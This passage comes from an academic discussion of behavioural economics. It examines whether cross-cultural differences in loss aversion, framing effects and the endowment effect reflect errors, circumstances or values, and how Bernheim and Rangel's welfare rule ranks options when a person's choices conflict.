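The dealers are not a general standard of good choice either. In another experiment, professional card dealers violated the dominance principle by valuing a collection less when it contained extra cards. Market experience may teach people to trade readily without making them consistent in other ways.

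### Help from relatives

In *Cross-National Differences in Risk Preference and Lay Predictions*, Hsee and Weber (1999) asked students in Chicago and Shanghai to choose between sure sums and coin tosses, such as $400 for certain or an even chance of $2,000. On a scale from 1 to 8, where 8 meant always taking the risk, the Americans averaged 3.41 and the Chinese 4.23. Students in both countries had expected Americans to take more risks.

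Hsee and Weber's explanation, the cushion hypothesis, is that Chinese people can more often count on money from relatives if a risk turns out badly. If so, the difference should appear in financial risks but not in academic or medical ones, because relatives can help someone who has lost money but can do little about a poor mark or a lasting headache. To test this, Hsee and Weber gave new groups of students choices about investments, essay topics and medicines. The Chinese took more risks than the Americans with investments, scoring 2.63 against 2.26 on a scale from 1 to 4. There was no significant difference for essays or medicines, which suggests that the Chinese students were not simply bolder or worse at handling probabilities.

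The Chinese students could ask an average of 6.5 relatives for financial help, compared with 3.4 for the Americans. The numbers who could offer emotional support were almost the same. When the researchers controlled for the number of financial helpers, nationality no longer had a statistically significant effect on investment choices. The test statistic fell from 2.97 to 1.76, below the significance threshold of about 2, so the effect weakened but did not clearly disappear.

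One result from the first experiment fits the hypothesis badly. The difference between Chicago and Shanghai was largest for questions about winnings, where the worst outcome was to receive nothing. Someone who fails to win a hypothetical $100 has lost no money and needs no help. The cushion may explain some willingness to invest, but something else must have affected the answers about winnings.

A small calculation shows how a cushion could produce the difference between the invented populations A and B, who face an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100. Let c be the share of a loss that relatives will pay. The gamble is then worth

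75 − 50 × λ × (1 − c).

Suppose both populations have λ = 2.0. In B nobody helps with losses (c = 0), so the gamble is worth 75 − 100 = −25. In A relatives pay 35 per cent of any loss (c = 0.35), so the gamble is worth 75 − 65 = +10. An observer who did not know about the relatives would conclude that A's λ was 1.3, even though both populations care equally about losses and have correctly judged what is at stake for them.

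This depends on relatives sharing losses more than winnings. If A's relatives also took 35 per cent of any prize, the gamble would be worth about 49 − 65 = −16, and A would refuse it. At least in this simple model, sharing gains and losses equally makes the gamble smaller but no more attractive. A researcher would therefore need to know what relatives expect from someone who wins, as well as whether the society is collectivist.

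The relatives' welfare matters too. If they weigh losses in the same way, an even chance of paying 35 lowers their welfare by 35 units. Adding this −35 to the gambler's +10 gives −25, the same as the gamble's value in B. The gambler is right to accept on personal grounds, but an official who adds up everyone's welfare has no reason to think that the gamble does more good in A.

A cushion can also fail when a policy affects the whole family. An official considering a benefit that pays either 150 more or 100 less might observe that people in A accept private gambles with the same payoffs. But if a single coin toss sets everyone's benefit, the relatives lose at the same time as the person they would have helped. The past choices of people in A would then be a poor guide to whether the policy is good for them.

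### How risky the gamble seems

If help from relatives makes a gamble safer, people who expect help should see less risk in it. In *Cross-cultural Differences in Risk Perception*, Weber and Hsee (1998) showed 283 students in the United States, China, Poland and Germany the possible outcomes of 12 investments and their probabilities. Each student stated the most they would pay for each investment and rated its riskiness from 0 to 100.

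The investments had an average expected value of $682. Chinese students would pay $487 on average, Poles $352 and Americans $320, with Germans close to the Americans. The Chinese students also rated the investments least risky, at 41.9 on average, and the Americans rated them most risky, at 52.2. The Chinese students may have offered more because they saw less risk, rather than because they minded it less, as the prices alone would suggest.

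To separate these possibilities, Weber and Hsee fitted an equation to each student's answers:

price = a + b₁ × expected value + b₂ × perceived risk.

The coefficient b₂ shows how much the price changes when the investment seems one point riskier. A negative b₂ means the student pays less for investments that seem riskier. The researchers classed 67 to 76 per cent of students in each country as averse to perceived risk in this sense, with no significant difference between countries. They concluded that the populations differed mainly in how much risk they saw and were similar in how they felt about it.

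The evidence for similar feelings is weaker than this classification suggests. The classification groups students who strongly dislike risk with those who mildly dislike it. The average b₂ was −1.59 for Americans and −0.66 for the Chinese, which would be a large difference in attitude if it were real. The estimates were too noisy to establish that, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Students may also rate an investment as less risky because they like it, in which case the ratings partly reflect the preference they are supposed to explain.

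Weber and Hsee suggest that the lower Chinese risk ratings may be accurate, because relatives really would soften the loss. "Risky" can refer to the chance of losing, which was printed on the page and the same for everyone, or to how badly a loss would affect the person's life. A student who misremembers the printed chance is wrong, but one who expects an uncle to help is wrong only if the uncle wouldn't, for example because he has no money.

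A false belief can produce the same choice as a cushion. Suppose a member of A has λ = 2.0 and no helpful relatives, but thinks the coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing the right way. That person values the gamble at 0.6 × 150 − 0.4 × 2 × 100 = +10 and accepts it. After learning that the coin is fair, the person would value it at −25 and refuse, as B does. Here A's choice is the error, although A looks closer to the economist's ideal of λ = 1.

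Populations may also differ in how soon they treat a new situation as normal. In *A Cross-Cultural Study of Reference Point Adaptation*, Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2008) asked students in China, South Korea and the United States about a share that had risen from $30 to $36. The students said what price would now make them as happy as that rise had. The Asian students' answers averaged about $42.15, and the Americans' about $39.63. If happiness depends on how far the price is above a reference point, that point had risen by about $6.15 for the Asian students and $3.63 for the Americans.

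After the price fell from $30 to $24, starting points also moved further among the Asian students, to about $25.79, compared with $27.44 for the Americans. At $24, the Asian students would still feel a loss of $1.79 and the Americans a loss of $3.44. Two investors with the same λ could therefore make different choices because one has adapted to more of the loss.

Arkes and colleagues attribute the difference partly to loss aversion and partly to a greater expectation among East Asians that good and bad fortune will reverse. That expectation is a belief we can check against share prices. Adjusting quickly to a loss is harder to call correct or mistaken. It spares a person some disappointment and may prevent a desperate attempt to win the money back, but it may also lead them to accept a bad situation too soon.

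### Whether variation or origin settles the matter

The fact that an anomaly varies between cultures does not by itself show that it reflects a cultural value. People may not have learned the pattern at all. Under the cushion hypothesis, for example, they respond differently because their circumstances differ, without having learned different attitudes to loss. Even a pattern that people did learn from their culture may be a mistake, since people also learn false beliefs from their culture, such as those about medicine and luck.

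The Müller-Lyer illusion shows how a pattern could vary by culture and still be an error. It consists of two lines of equal length, one ending in ordinary arrowheads and the other in fins that open outwards. To most people in Western countries, the line with the outward fins looks longer. Researchers in the 1960s reported that the illusion was much weaker in some other societies, and some suggested that people learn it by growing up among buildings with square corners. The size and cause of these differences are now disputed. But even if the illusion is entirely learned, seeing one line as longer is still an error, because the lines measure the same.

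Food tastes vary across cultures at least as much as these choice patterns do. Many people who grew up with strong cheese or fermented fish enjoy it, and many others find it disgusting. Neither group is wrong, because there is no fact about how good the fish tastes apart from how it tastes to someone. Sound preferences can therefore differ between cultures, so variation alone doesn't show that a choice pattern is a distortion.

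The length of a line does not depend on who is looking at it, so people who disagree about the lines are giving incompatible answers to the same question, and at least some of them must be wrong. But two people who disagree about the fish can both be reporting their own experience correctly. We therefore have to ask whether populations are answering the same question before drawing any conclusion from a difference between them.

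Choice anomalies involve questions of both fact and taste. People can be wrong about the chance that a coin lands heads or the amount an uncle would pay, just as they can be wrong about the length of a line. How much it hurts to lose 100 is more like a taste, since two people can differ on it without either being mistaken. A single estimate of λ can reflect all three, so neither comparison applies to the whole estimate.

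Even tastes can rest on mistakes. A person can be wrong about whether a fish is safe to eat, or can refuse it for years and then find it delicious. People can also mispredict how much a loss will hurt.

The illusion also shows why we should not use one population as the standard for another. If some foragers judge the lines more accurately than students in Chicago, researchers from either group can establish this by measuring the lines with a ruler. The foragers' accuracy would not make them better judges of other pictures, just as the dealers' readiness to trade did not protect them from other inconsistencies.

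Sunstein (2022), in *On the limited policy relevance of evolutionary explanations*, argues that even if loss aversion is universal or a product of evolution, it does not follow that it is rational. An evolved tendency to favour the present might have helped early humans who had little reason to plan decades ahead, but it can leave people poor in old age. Evolution might also help explain some cruelty to animals, but that would not justify it.

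Sunstein imagines two nations whose people favour the present, are overconfident and judge risks by how easily examples come to mind. People in Darwinia evolved these habits, while people in Durkheimia learned them from their culture. If the habits do the same damage in both nations, it is not clear that their governments should act differently. The origin might affect which remedy works, but this is uncertain too, because a cultural habit can be hard to change and an evolved one easy.

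Adam Oliver suggests that people may take or avoid risks in ways that suited scarcity and abundance, and that such choices may still be reasonable. Someone who has no safe way to meet a basic need has good reason to gamble. Sunstein replies that this may describe some gamblers, but others are in trouble because they gambled. Whether the gamble is reasonable then depends on the gambler's present situation, and the evolutionary history adds little to the defence.

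Sunstein is less convincing on money. He notes that someone who keeps choosing a sure $100 over an 80 per cent chance of $140 will lose a lot over a lifetime. The gamble is worth $112 on average, so someone who refuses it 100 times gives up an average of $1,200. Someone who took it every time would have only about a 2 per cent chance of ending up with less than the sure $10,000. This is a strong argument against always refusing, provided that the person wants more money and will face many such choices. It is much weaker for a single choice by someone who needs $100 for tomorrow's rent. Sunstein himself holds that welfare matters rather than money, and an argument from evolution cannot show whether refusing the gamble is right or wrong.

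Findings from the isolated Hadza already cast doubt on whether the endowment effect is universal, and studies of apes give mixed results. In one experiment, chimpanzees preferred to keep food they already had but showed the opposite tendency with toys. Capuchin monkeys do show the effect in laboratories, but Apicella and colleagues point out that researchers had trained the monkeys to trade. Evolution may have supplied the capacity for the effect, with particular circumstances bringing it out, but none of this would settle whether a modern owner should sell a mug.

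### Facts that would tell the causes apart

A member of A might accept the gamble because losses matter less to them, because relatives would pay part of a loss, or because they misjudge the odds. In the examples above, each explanation makes the gamble worth exactly +10. Observing more choices of the same kind could therefore give a more precise estimate of that value without showing which explanation is correct.

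When people in one culture accept a gamble that people in another refuse, a false belief about the odds may explain the difference. A researcher can test for this by asking both groups what they think the chances are, correcting any mistakes and offering the gamble again. People who then change their minds were relying on the mistake. Correcting only the group that refused would be misleading, because the group that accepted might also be relying on a mistaken belief.

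To test for a cushion, researchers could ask people which relatives would pay, how often those relatives have done so, and what they expect after a win. They could also compare people in the same population who have many helpful relatives with those who have none. If the cushion explains A's choices, people without helpful relatives should choose like people in B. An official would then have a reason to provide insurance in B, which would change what people there have at stake. The official would not have to tell them that their feelings about loss are wrong.

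The endowment effect needs a different test, in which an experimenter could offer owners a small payment to exchange their mug for an identical one. Owners who refuse, even though they trust the experimenter and agree that the mugs are identical, seem to care about that particular mug. If owners accept the exchange but demand a high price to go home without any mug, attachment to that particular mug cannot explain the price. If owners refuse to trade because they fear the trade will go wrong, more of them should agree when they can reverse it the next day.

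Some people in B will probably know the odds, expect no help and still refuse the gamble. Whether refusing serves their aims depends on how much losing would actually hurt them and whether they would stand by the choice after thinking it over.

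## When a change of wording is a reason to choose differently

A person in B who refuses the gamble can point to a loss that would hurt. Framing effects look harder to defend, because only the description changes. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, the share of people choosing the certain programme was 50 percentage points lower when the question described deaths instead of lives saved. If the groups who read the two versions were alike, at least half the people in them would have changed their choice with the wording. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the same reversal among university staff and physicians.

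Both programmes save 200 people on average, so a cautious person can reasonably choose the certain one and a bold person the gamble. But someone who is cautious under one description and bold under the other violates the principle of invariance. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman say that if a person would on reflection regard two descriptions as the same problem, both should lead to the same choice, even when the person doesn't stop to reflect. They regard invariance as essential, though they note that many theorists have given up other principles of rational choice to accommodate what people do.

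They also describe a choice between two treatments for lung cancer. Surgery kills 10 patients in 100 during or soon after the operation, but 34 are alive after five years. Nobody dies during radiation treatment, but only 22 in 100 are alive after five years. The share of respondents who preferred radiation rose from 18 per cent when they read these figures as numbers of survivors to 44 per cent when they read them as numbers of deaths. The wording affected experienced physicians as much as patients.

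Two descriptions pose the same problem only if the person, on reflection, finds no difference between them that bears on the choice. People who defend framing effects have proposed three differences that might matter: what the wording reveals about the speaker, which social norm it invokes, and which of the person's values it draws attention to.

### What a speaker's words imply

A cup that is half full is also half empty, but people don't pick between the two phrases at random. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, therefore distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is. They are information equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. Sher and McKenzie argue that a framing effect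 is irrational only if the descriptions are information equivalent.

In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie describe in more detail one of their experiments, which shows how speakers choose their wording. Participants rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When black came up exactly three times, 83 per cent of those whose die had one black side reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36 per cent of those whose die had five. Three black rolls is a lot for a die with one black side, and people tend to mention whatever there is more of than they expected. Listeners seem to pick this up. In another experiment, people had a full glass and an empty one and were asked for either a "half-full" or a "half-empty" cup. Those asked for a "half-empty" cup were more likely to pour from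 the full glass into the empty one and hand over the glass that had been full.

An invented example shows why a patient might do well to respond to such cues. Suppose that half of all new treatments are better than the standard one. Doctors in one society describe 80 per cent of the better treatments by their survival rate, but only 40 per cent of the worse ones, and describe the rest by their death rate. A patient who hears a survival rate can work out that the chance of a better treatment is

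(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67.

For a patient who hears a death rate, the chance is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25.

The wording is evidence for most patients because they don't know what is normal for the disease, though a patient who does know learns nothing from it.

Suppose that doctors in a second society mention survival 90 per cent of the time, whatever the treatment, because talking about death is impolite. The chance of a better treatment is then 0.5 under either wording, so a patient has no reason to respond to the wording. If patients in both societies reason perfectly, those in the first will show a framing effect and those in the second will not. An observer who treated the second society as the standard would mistake good inference for bias. But a patient who moved from the first society to the second and kept responding to the wording would hold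 a false belief about the doctor until they learned the local habit.

If people respond to wording because of what it reveals, they should respond less when they have reason to distrust the speaker. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) tested this in six experiments with 1,211 people. Framing effects shrank consistently when the speaker and the listener were competing rather than cooperating. By the same logic, a population with good reason to distrust its officials should be less affected by how those officials word a programme. However, the effects shrank only sometimes when the speaker had little freedom to choose the wording. This second result fits the theory poorly, because words that a speaker had to use reveal little about what the speaker thinks. Perhaps people apply a habit from ordinary conversation without checking whether it fits the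 situation.

Listeners also differ in how much they infer. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (*How syntax promotes stereotypes*, 2026) gave American adults a report on research that found no difference between girls and boys at maths. Some read that girls do as well as boys, which tends to imply that boys set the standard, and others read that boys do as well as girls. The participants then said which sex was naturally better at maths. In a separate test, they inferred a journalist's beliefs from similar sentences. Those whose answers about maths matched the report's implication scored 80 per cent on this test, compared with 70 per cent for the others.

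So people can be more influenced by wording because they are more skilled with language. But even if readers correctly infer that the writer thinks boys are better, the report gave them no reason to agree. The experiment shows that individuals differ in what they infer, but the participants were all American, so it doesn't show whether cultures differ too.

The main objection to information leakage is that it has not been shown to explain the disease problem. Both programmes in that problem are described in the same terms, so the word "saved" would have to favour the certain programme over the gamble, and it is not obvious why it should. Sher and McKenzie looked for a link by giving people a neutral description, asking which programme they preferred, and then having them describe both to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81 per cent described it in terms of lives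 saved, compared with 48 per cent of those who preferred the gamble. This suggests that the wording of the certain programme can reveal a preference. But when people described the gamble, they usually mentioned both the lives it might save and the deaths it might cause, whereas the standard problem mentions only one. Sher and McKenzie say they don't know whether leakage matters in problems of this kind. Nearly two decades later, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, still regard the question as open.

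A simpler possibility is that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", which would make the certain programme better than the gamble. If they also read "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die", the certain programme would be worse than the gamble. Choosing it under the first wording and rejecting it under the second would then be correct both times. A 1995 experiment supports this idea, because the framing effect disappeared when the wording spelled out what would happen to all 600 people. McKenzie and colleagues are doubtful, because similar reversals occur with gambles for money, where hardly anyone would read a stated sum as a minimum.

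### Which norm applies

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing something beyond the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms. In one of Sen's examples, a guest offered fruit after dinner takes nothing if there is one apple in the basket, but takes an apple if there are two. This breaks a standard condition of consistency, under which someone who would rather take nothing than a particular apple should not choose that apple just because a second is added. Yet the guest has an obvious reason to leave the last apple, since taking it would leave none for anybody else.

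Sen's example changes the menu, but a change of wording can also give someone a reason to choose differently when it alters what accepting would mean. Suppose one apple is left and eating it is worth 3 to the guest. The host can ask "Would you like the apple?" or "Would you help me finish the fruit?"

In one society, hosts feel obliged to offer the last piece of food, and a considerate guest declines. The guest values the apple at 3 and the rudeness of accepting it at −5, so taking it is worth 3 − 5 = −2 and the guest says no. When the host instead asks the guest to take the apple as a favour, accepting is not rude, so taking it is worth 3 and the guest says yes. The apple is the same and the guest's preferences have not changed. An economist who ignored the norm would have to record the guest as inconsistent, and might conclude from the first answer that the guest dislikes apples.

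In another society, hosts mean their offers literally and nobody minds who eats the last piece. Taking the apple is worth 3 whichever question the host asks, so a guest who declines the first offer and accepts the second lacks the reason that guests in the first society have for the same reversal. The reversal is unexplained but not necessarily an error, because the guest may have grown up in the first society, or may think the second question shows that the host really wants the apple gone. An observer could test whether politeness explains the refusal by leaving an apple where the guest can take it without depriving or offending anyone. If the guest still declines, politeness was probably not the reason.

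The problem with this defence is that it can excuse any choice. If "an apple" and "the last apple" are different outcomes, "200 saved" and "400 dead" might be too, and no choice would violate invariance. The best-known answer, from the philosopher John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991), is that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the last apple deprives another guest of one, and it is reasonable to care about that. It isn't reasonable to care about the colour of the ink on a menu, so a diner who orders fish when the ink is blue and meat when it is black can't claim to have faced different options.

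Broome's rule keeps the demand for consistency from being empty, but someone has to decide which differences are reasonable to care about. An outsider to the first society might think the difference between the host's two questions matters no more than the difference between the two colours of ink. An outsider who asked people there would learn that the norm exists and that declining the apple avoids a real offence, which is enough to clear the guest of inconsistency. An official who wants to know whether the norm serves the guest's welfare also needs to know whether the norm is a good one and whether the guest follows it willingly or from fear of gossip, which their answers would not show.

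The reversal in the disease problem is hard to justify by Broome's test, because the same number of people live and die under both descriptions and the official does the same thing to them. The disease, not the programme, causes the deaths under either description. Many moral codes treat causing a death as worse than failing to prevent one, but that distinction doesn't apply here, even if approving a programme under which "400 people will die" can feel like condemning them. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, argues that moral reasons may still explain reversals in many of the classic experiments. Such a reason would defend the usual answers only if it applied under one description and not the other, even for a person who understands that both describe the same deaths.

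### Two values and one act

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects even when people do understand this. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek king who must sacrifice his daughter before the goddess Artemis will let his fleet sail for Troy. Agamemnon would rather obey Artemis than fail his men, and would rather fail his men than murder his daughter. He also knows that obeying Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez argues that Agamemnon is not confused, because each description brings out something that matters, and a rational person facing a hard choice should be able to see it both ways.

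*Ceteris paribus preferences, rational farming effects, and the extensionality principle* (2022), one of the published replies, offers a way to describe Agamemnon without giving up invariance. It treats his preferences as holding only when other things are equal. He prefers obedience to failure if nothing else is at stake, but here his daughter's life is at stake, so that preference doesn't settle what he should do. It also argues that if the way Agamemnon sees an act is part of what he is choosing, then obedience and murder are different options, and invariance does not require him to treat them alike.

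In *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, Mandel (2022) objects that Bermúdez gives too little attention to whether the descriptions in framing experiments mean the same thing. If they don't, we can't use people's different answers to judge whether framing effects can be rational.

The more serious problem arises when Agamemnon has to act. Seeing the choice in two ways may help him think, but if he then does whatever the latest description favours, his decision depends on who spoke last. A priest can get the sacrifice by talking about Artemis, and the girl's mother can stop it by talking about murder. Bermúdez has a good case for considering both descriptions, but not for basing the decision on only one of them.

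McKenzie and colleagues have a partial answer. They point out that a reversal is an error under invariance only if one option is better for the person than the other, and a person's values may not be precise enough to rank them. The gamble that wins 150 or loses 100, for example, is worth 75 − 50λ. Suppose a person cares more about losses than gains but has never settled how much more, so that any λ from 1.3 to 2.0 fits their values equally well. The gamble is then worth anything from +10 to −25. Their values don't determine whether they should take it, so they make no error by accepting it under one wording and refusing it under another.

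This differs from indifference, because raising the prize to 160 would make an exactly indifferent person prefer the gamble. With imprecise values, the improved gamble is worth between −20 and +15, so the person still can't say which option is better.

Such choices can together leave the person worse off than they needed to be. Suppose they accept the gamble with a prize of 150 under one wording and later refuse the one with a prize of 160 under another. Each choice is permissible alone, but refusing the first gamble and accepting the second would have given them the same chance of losing 100 and a bigger prize, which is better for any λ. McKenzie and colleagues accept that people with incomplete preferences sometimes have to take their earlier choices into account. A person who remembers taking the first gamble has a reason to take the second, whatever the wording. Someone who answers a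 single question about a disease has no earlier choice to consider, so this defence is fairly strong for the classic experiment and weaker for decisions that people face every week.

Cultures might differ in how much wording affects choices because some have already agreed on how to rank conflicting values. Where everyone agrees that family comes before the state, Agamemnon's decision is easy and the priest's words would have little effect on it. People in a population that responds more to wording may therefore hold several values without an agreed ranking, or they may read carelessly. Their choices would look the same in both cases, so a researcher would have to ask them whether they saw that the descriptions were equivalent and why they answered differently.

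McKenzie and colleagues had participants answer both versions of a slightly modified disease problem, then see the two side by side and rate how reasonable it was to answer them differently, from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.4. Among the roughly one-fifth of participants who had changed their answer, it was 1.3, so most of them apparently didn't think they had made a mistake. Reading arguments for and against invariance hardly changed the ratings. Kahneman and Tversky had reported that puzzled respondents wished to be consistent, but they gave no figures. In two experiments from 1993, 69 and 47 per cent of the people who showed the framing effect agreed afterwards that they should have treated the versions alike. People may defend an answer partly because they have just given it, but these results make it hard to claim that respondents generally consider their own choices mistaken.

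### Other countries and other languages

The framing effect appeared in every country of the 19-country replication, which suggests that susceptibility to wording is widespread. It is harder to establish whether culture changes the size of the effect. In the experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, 71 per cent chose the certain programme under the "saved" wording and 55 per cent under the "die" wording, a gap of 16 points compared with 50 in the original experiment. Each person saw both versions, and the figures cover only the 53 per cent of participants who passed a fairly hard comprehension question. If changes in design can shrink the effect this much, researchers can compare two countries only by running the same experiment with similar people in both.

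Even then, translation creates a problem specific to framing. A translator can preserve the logical content of "200 people will be saved" and still choose a verb that sounds more hopeful, or more official, than the English one. The two versions would describe the same programme but lead listeners to infer different things about it. To attribute a difference between countries to these inferences, researchers would need to measure how speakers in each country normally choose between the two frames, as well as how listeners respond.

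Experiments on bilingual people avoid comparing one population with another. In *The Foreign-Language Effect*, Keysar, Hayakawa and An (2012) gave people framing problems in either their native language or a foreign language. In their native language, people avoided risk when the problem described gains and sought it when the problem described losses. This difference disappeared in the foreign language in all four experiments.

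Later work supports a narrower effect of language on choice. Circi, Gatti and colleagues (2021), in *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, pooled earlier studies and found that people are less averse to risk in a foreign language. But someone can become bolder under both descriptions of a choice and still be just as affected by the wording. Vives, Aparici and Costa (2018), in *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making*, ran six studies and found that a foreign language made no detectable difference to two other habits: judging a decision by how it turned out, and judging how likely something is by how typical it seems. They suggest that a foreign language affects only choices in which emotion plays a part. The literature is still fairly small. Purpuri, Vasta and colleagues (2025), in *A review of the foreign language effect across domains*, found 28 articles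 that met their criteria, covering moral choices and judgements of cause as well as risk.

Some researchers have suggested that presenting choices in a foreign language could improve decisions, which assumes that the native-language answer is worse. If "400 people will die" frightens people into a gamble they would otherwise reject, and a foreign language dulls the fear, the assumption may be right. But people also miss implications in a foreign language. A patient who doesn't notice that a doctor has chosen to talk about deaths will answer more consistently than a native speaker, but may know less about the treatment. People who understood so little that they guessed would show no framing effect. Circi and colleagues found that proficiency did not change the effect of a foreign language, but they could test this only for moral choices.

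Researchers could separate these explanations by asking bilingual people, in each language, what a speaker's wording suggests about the options. If people infer less in the foreign language, and those who infer least are also the least affected by the wording, they are probably missing information in that language. If they infer just as much but the wording no longer sways them, a weaker emotional response is the better explanation. Even then, researchers would not know which answer is right, because fear of a certain loss may distort a person's choice or may be part of what the person cares about.

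## Ranking options only where choices agree

Economists who can't tell which of a person's conflicting choices to trust can still use the choices that agree. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, base a rule for judging welfare on this idea, called the unambiguous choice relation. Economists can apply the rule without calling anyone irrational, but it leaves some options unranked, and it tends to leave more unranked in populations with larger anomalies.

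### How the rule works

Bernheim and Rangel divide every decision into two parts. One is the set of options that the person can choose from. The other is the condition under which the person chooses, such as the wording, the time of the decision or which option is the default. A condition may change what the person picks, but an official choosing on the person's behalf would ignore it. An option x ranks above an option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the condition and whatever else is on offer. If C(X, d) stands for what the person chooses from the set X under the condition d, then

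x P* y if y is not in C(X, d) for any d and any X that contains both x and y.

In a 2016 article, Bernheim gives the example of Norma, who always chooses an apple when one is available and never chooses an orange when she can have another fruit. Her choice between a pear and a banana depends on the conditions under which she chooses. The apple therefore ranks first and the orange last, so replacing Norma's orange with a pear makes her better off. The pear and the banana are unranked relative to each other, so the ranking doesn't show whether swapping one for the other would help her.

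The rule also works when choices go in a circle. Suppose someone picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, but picks a when all three are available. This person never chooses b when a is available, so a ranks above b. They never choose c when b is available, so b ranks above c. But a and c stay unranked, because the person chose c from the pair and a from all three. The rule can never produce a circular ranking, because the person must pick something when all the options in the circle are available together, and none of the others can then rank above that pick.

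So an official can never use the rule to show that a person should have chosen a different option from those available. Bernheim proved that only this rule meets three requirements: the ranking contains no circles, an option ranks below another if the person never chooses it when the other is available, and no option ranks above one that the person chose over it. Anyone who ranks options by how often a person chooses them has to give up the last requirement. If Norma takes the pear 99 times and the banana once, a count would rank the pear higher, but Bernheim and Rangel's rule would not.

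*Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) points out that ranking options only where choices agree can leave many options unranked. It shows that economists can sometimes infer more rankings from ordinary choices at varying prices if they assume a particular model of how people pay attention, though these extra rankings are only as reliable as the model.

Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, explains why the rule relies on choices instead of trying to work out the goals behind them. Someone who always splits a prize equally to avoid guilt might still be happier if another person imposed an unequal split in their favour. Offering them the chance to have it imposed would not reveal this, because accepting the offer would also make them feel guilty.

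The rule also leaves options unranked when people plan one thing and later do another, because it counts both choices. Many economists count only the plan, on the grounds that people lack self-control in the moment. Bernheim replies that many cultures value living in the moment, and wonders whether this standard just reflects the views of successful workaholics who think everyone should be like them.

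### The same mug in two groups

The 2010 American mug experiment shows how the rule treats two groups with anomalies of different sizes. Among European Americans, the average price was $1.78 for buyers and $5.02 for sellers. Among Asians and Asian Americans, it was $3.08 for buyers and $4.68 for sellers. For simplicity, we treat each group as one typical person with these two prices, although buyers and sellers were different students and an average may not match any student's price.

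The options are a mug and a sum of money, and the condition is whether the person starts with the mug. Among European Americans, the typical buyer will pay at most $1.78 for the mug, and the typical seller will accept no less than $5.02. For any sum between these prices, the typical buyer keeps the money and the typical seller keeps the mug, so the rule does not rank the options. This unranked range is $3.24 wide for European Americans and $1.60 wide for Asians and Asian Americans.

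| Sum of money | European Americans | Asians and Asian Americans |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | Mug ranks higher | Mug ranks higher |
| $2.50 | Unranked | Mug ranks higher |
| $4.00 | Unranked | Unranked |
| $4.80 | Unranked | Money ranks higher |
| $5.50 | Money ranks higher | Money ranks higher |

At $2.50, an Asian or Asian American buyer would buy the mug and a seller would keep it, so the rule ranks the mug above the money. A European American seller would also keep it, but a buyer would not buy it, so the rule does not rank the two. The band of prices where buyers' and sellers' choices conflict is narrower for Asians and Asian Americans and lies entirely inside the band for European Americans. Whenever the rule ranks the options for European Americans, it therefore ranks them the same way for Asians and Asian Americans.

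The wider band can also prevent a decision about both groups together. Suppose an official could give 100 people in each group a mug, at $2.50 per mug. For the Asian and Asian American group alone, the mugs are worth at least $308 and cost $250, so the plan is worthwhile. For both groups together, the mugs are worth between $486 and $970 and cost $500, so the official can't tell whether the plan is worthwhile.

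The same thing happens with gambles. When they think in totals, populations A and B, with λ of 1.3 and 2.0, both accept an even chance of winning G or losing 100 if G is above 100. When they think in gains and losses, they accept only if G is above 100λ. The rule gives no ranking for prizes between 100 and 130 in A, or between 100 and 200 in B. At a prize of 150, the rule ranks accepting above refusing in A but doesn't rank them in B. As λ approaches 1, the unranked range shrinks to nothing. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that their method approaches standard welfare economics as the anomalies shrink.

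A neutral rule therefore gives less guidance about the population with the larger anomaly. An official who must decide anyway needs another basis, such as keeping the status quo or following a personal view of what is good for people. Members of B would then be less protected than members of A from having an outsider's values imposed on them, even though the rule does not count either group's choices as errors.

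A band can also be wide because researchers have tested a population under more conditions, since adding a condition can widen a band but never narrow it. In the Chinese version of the mug experiment, students who wrote no essay had a band 8.06 yuan wide. Including the typical student's prices after writing about being unique or about friendships gives a band 16.62 yuan wide, running from 14.38 to 31.00 yuan. Most behavioural research has studied people in rich Western countries, so their choices may look less consistent partly because researchers have had more chances to find inconsistencies. A fair comparison would use the same conditions in both populations.

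### What counts as a condition

All these bands depend on the assumption that an official should ignore the starting point. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would change if an official made the decision instead. A red car stays red whoever chooses it, so its colour is part of the option. The moment at which a person chooses is part of the condition, because it refers to that person's own act of choosing.

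The mug is an awkward case for this test. Bernheim and Rangel include labelling an option as the status quo among their conditions, but owning a mug is more than a label. If an official takes the mug away, the owner may feel the loss as much as if they had sold it. Losing a mug and failing to get one would then be different outcomes, so the two prices would not conflict. An official would count $5.02 for each mug taken from a European American and $1.78 for each one given, and there would be no unranked band.

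Bernheim and Rangel say that economists can use their method no matter where they draw this line, and that it helps show when a disagreement is about the line. But someone still has to draw it, and one line may not suit both populations. The guest who declines the last apple cares about a norm that an outsider might treat as just wording. Bernheim's article suggests asking people what they care about, which is sensible here because the question is only whether the feature matters to them. An official would have to ask in each population.

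Salant and Rubinstein (2008) independently developed a similar way of describing choice in *(A, f)*, where A is the set of options and f is the frame. They too warn that some features that look like frames are relevant to the decision. They also doubt that economists should infer a person's well-being from a ranking built on choices, partly because such a ranking can reflect what people notice as well as what they want.

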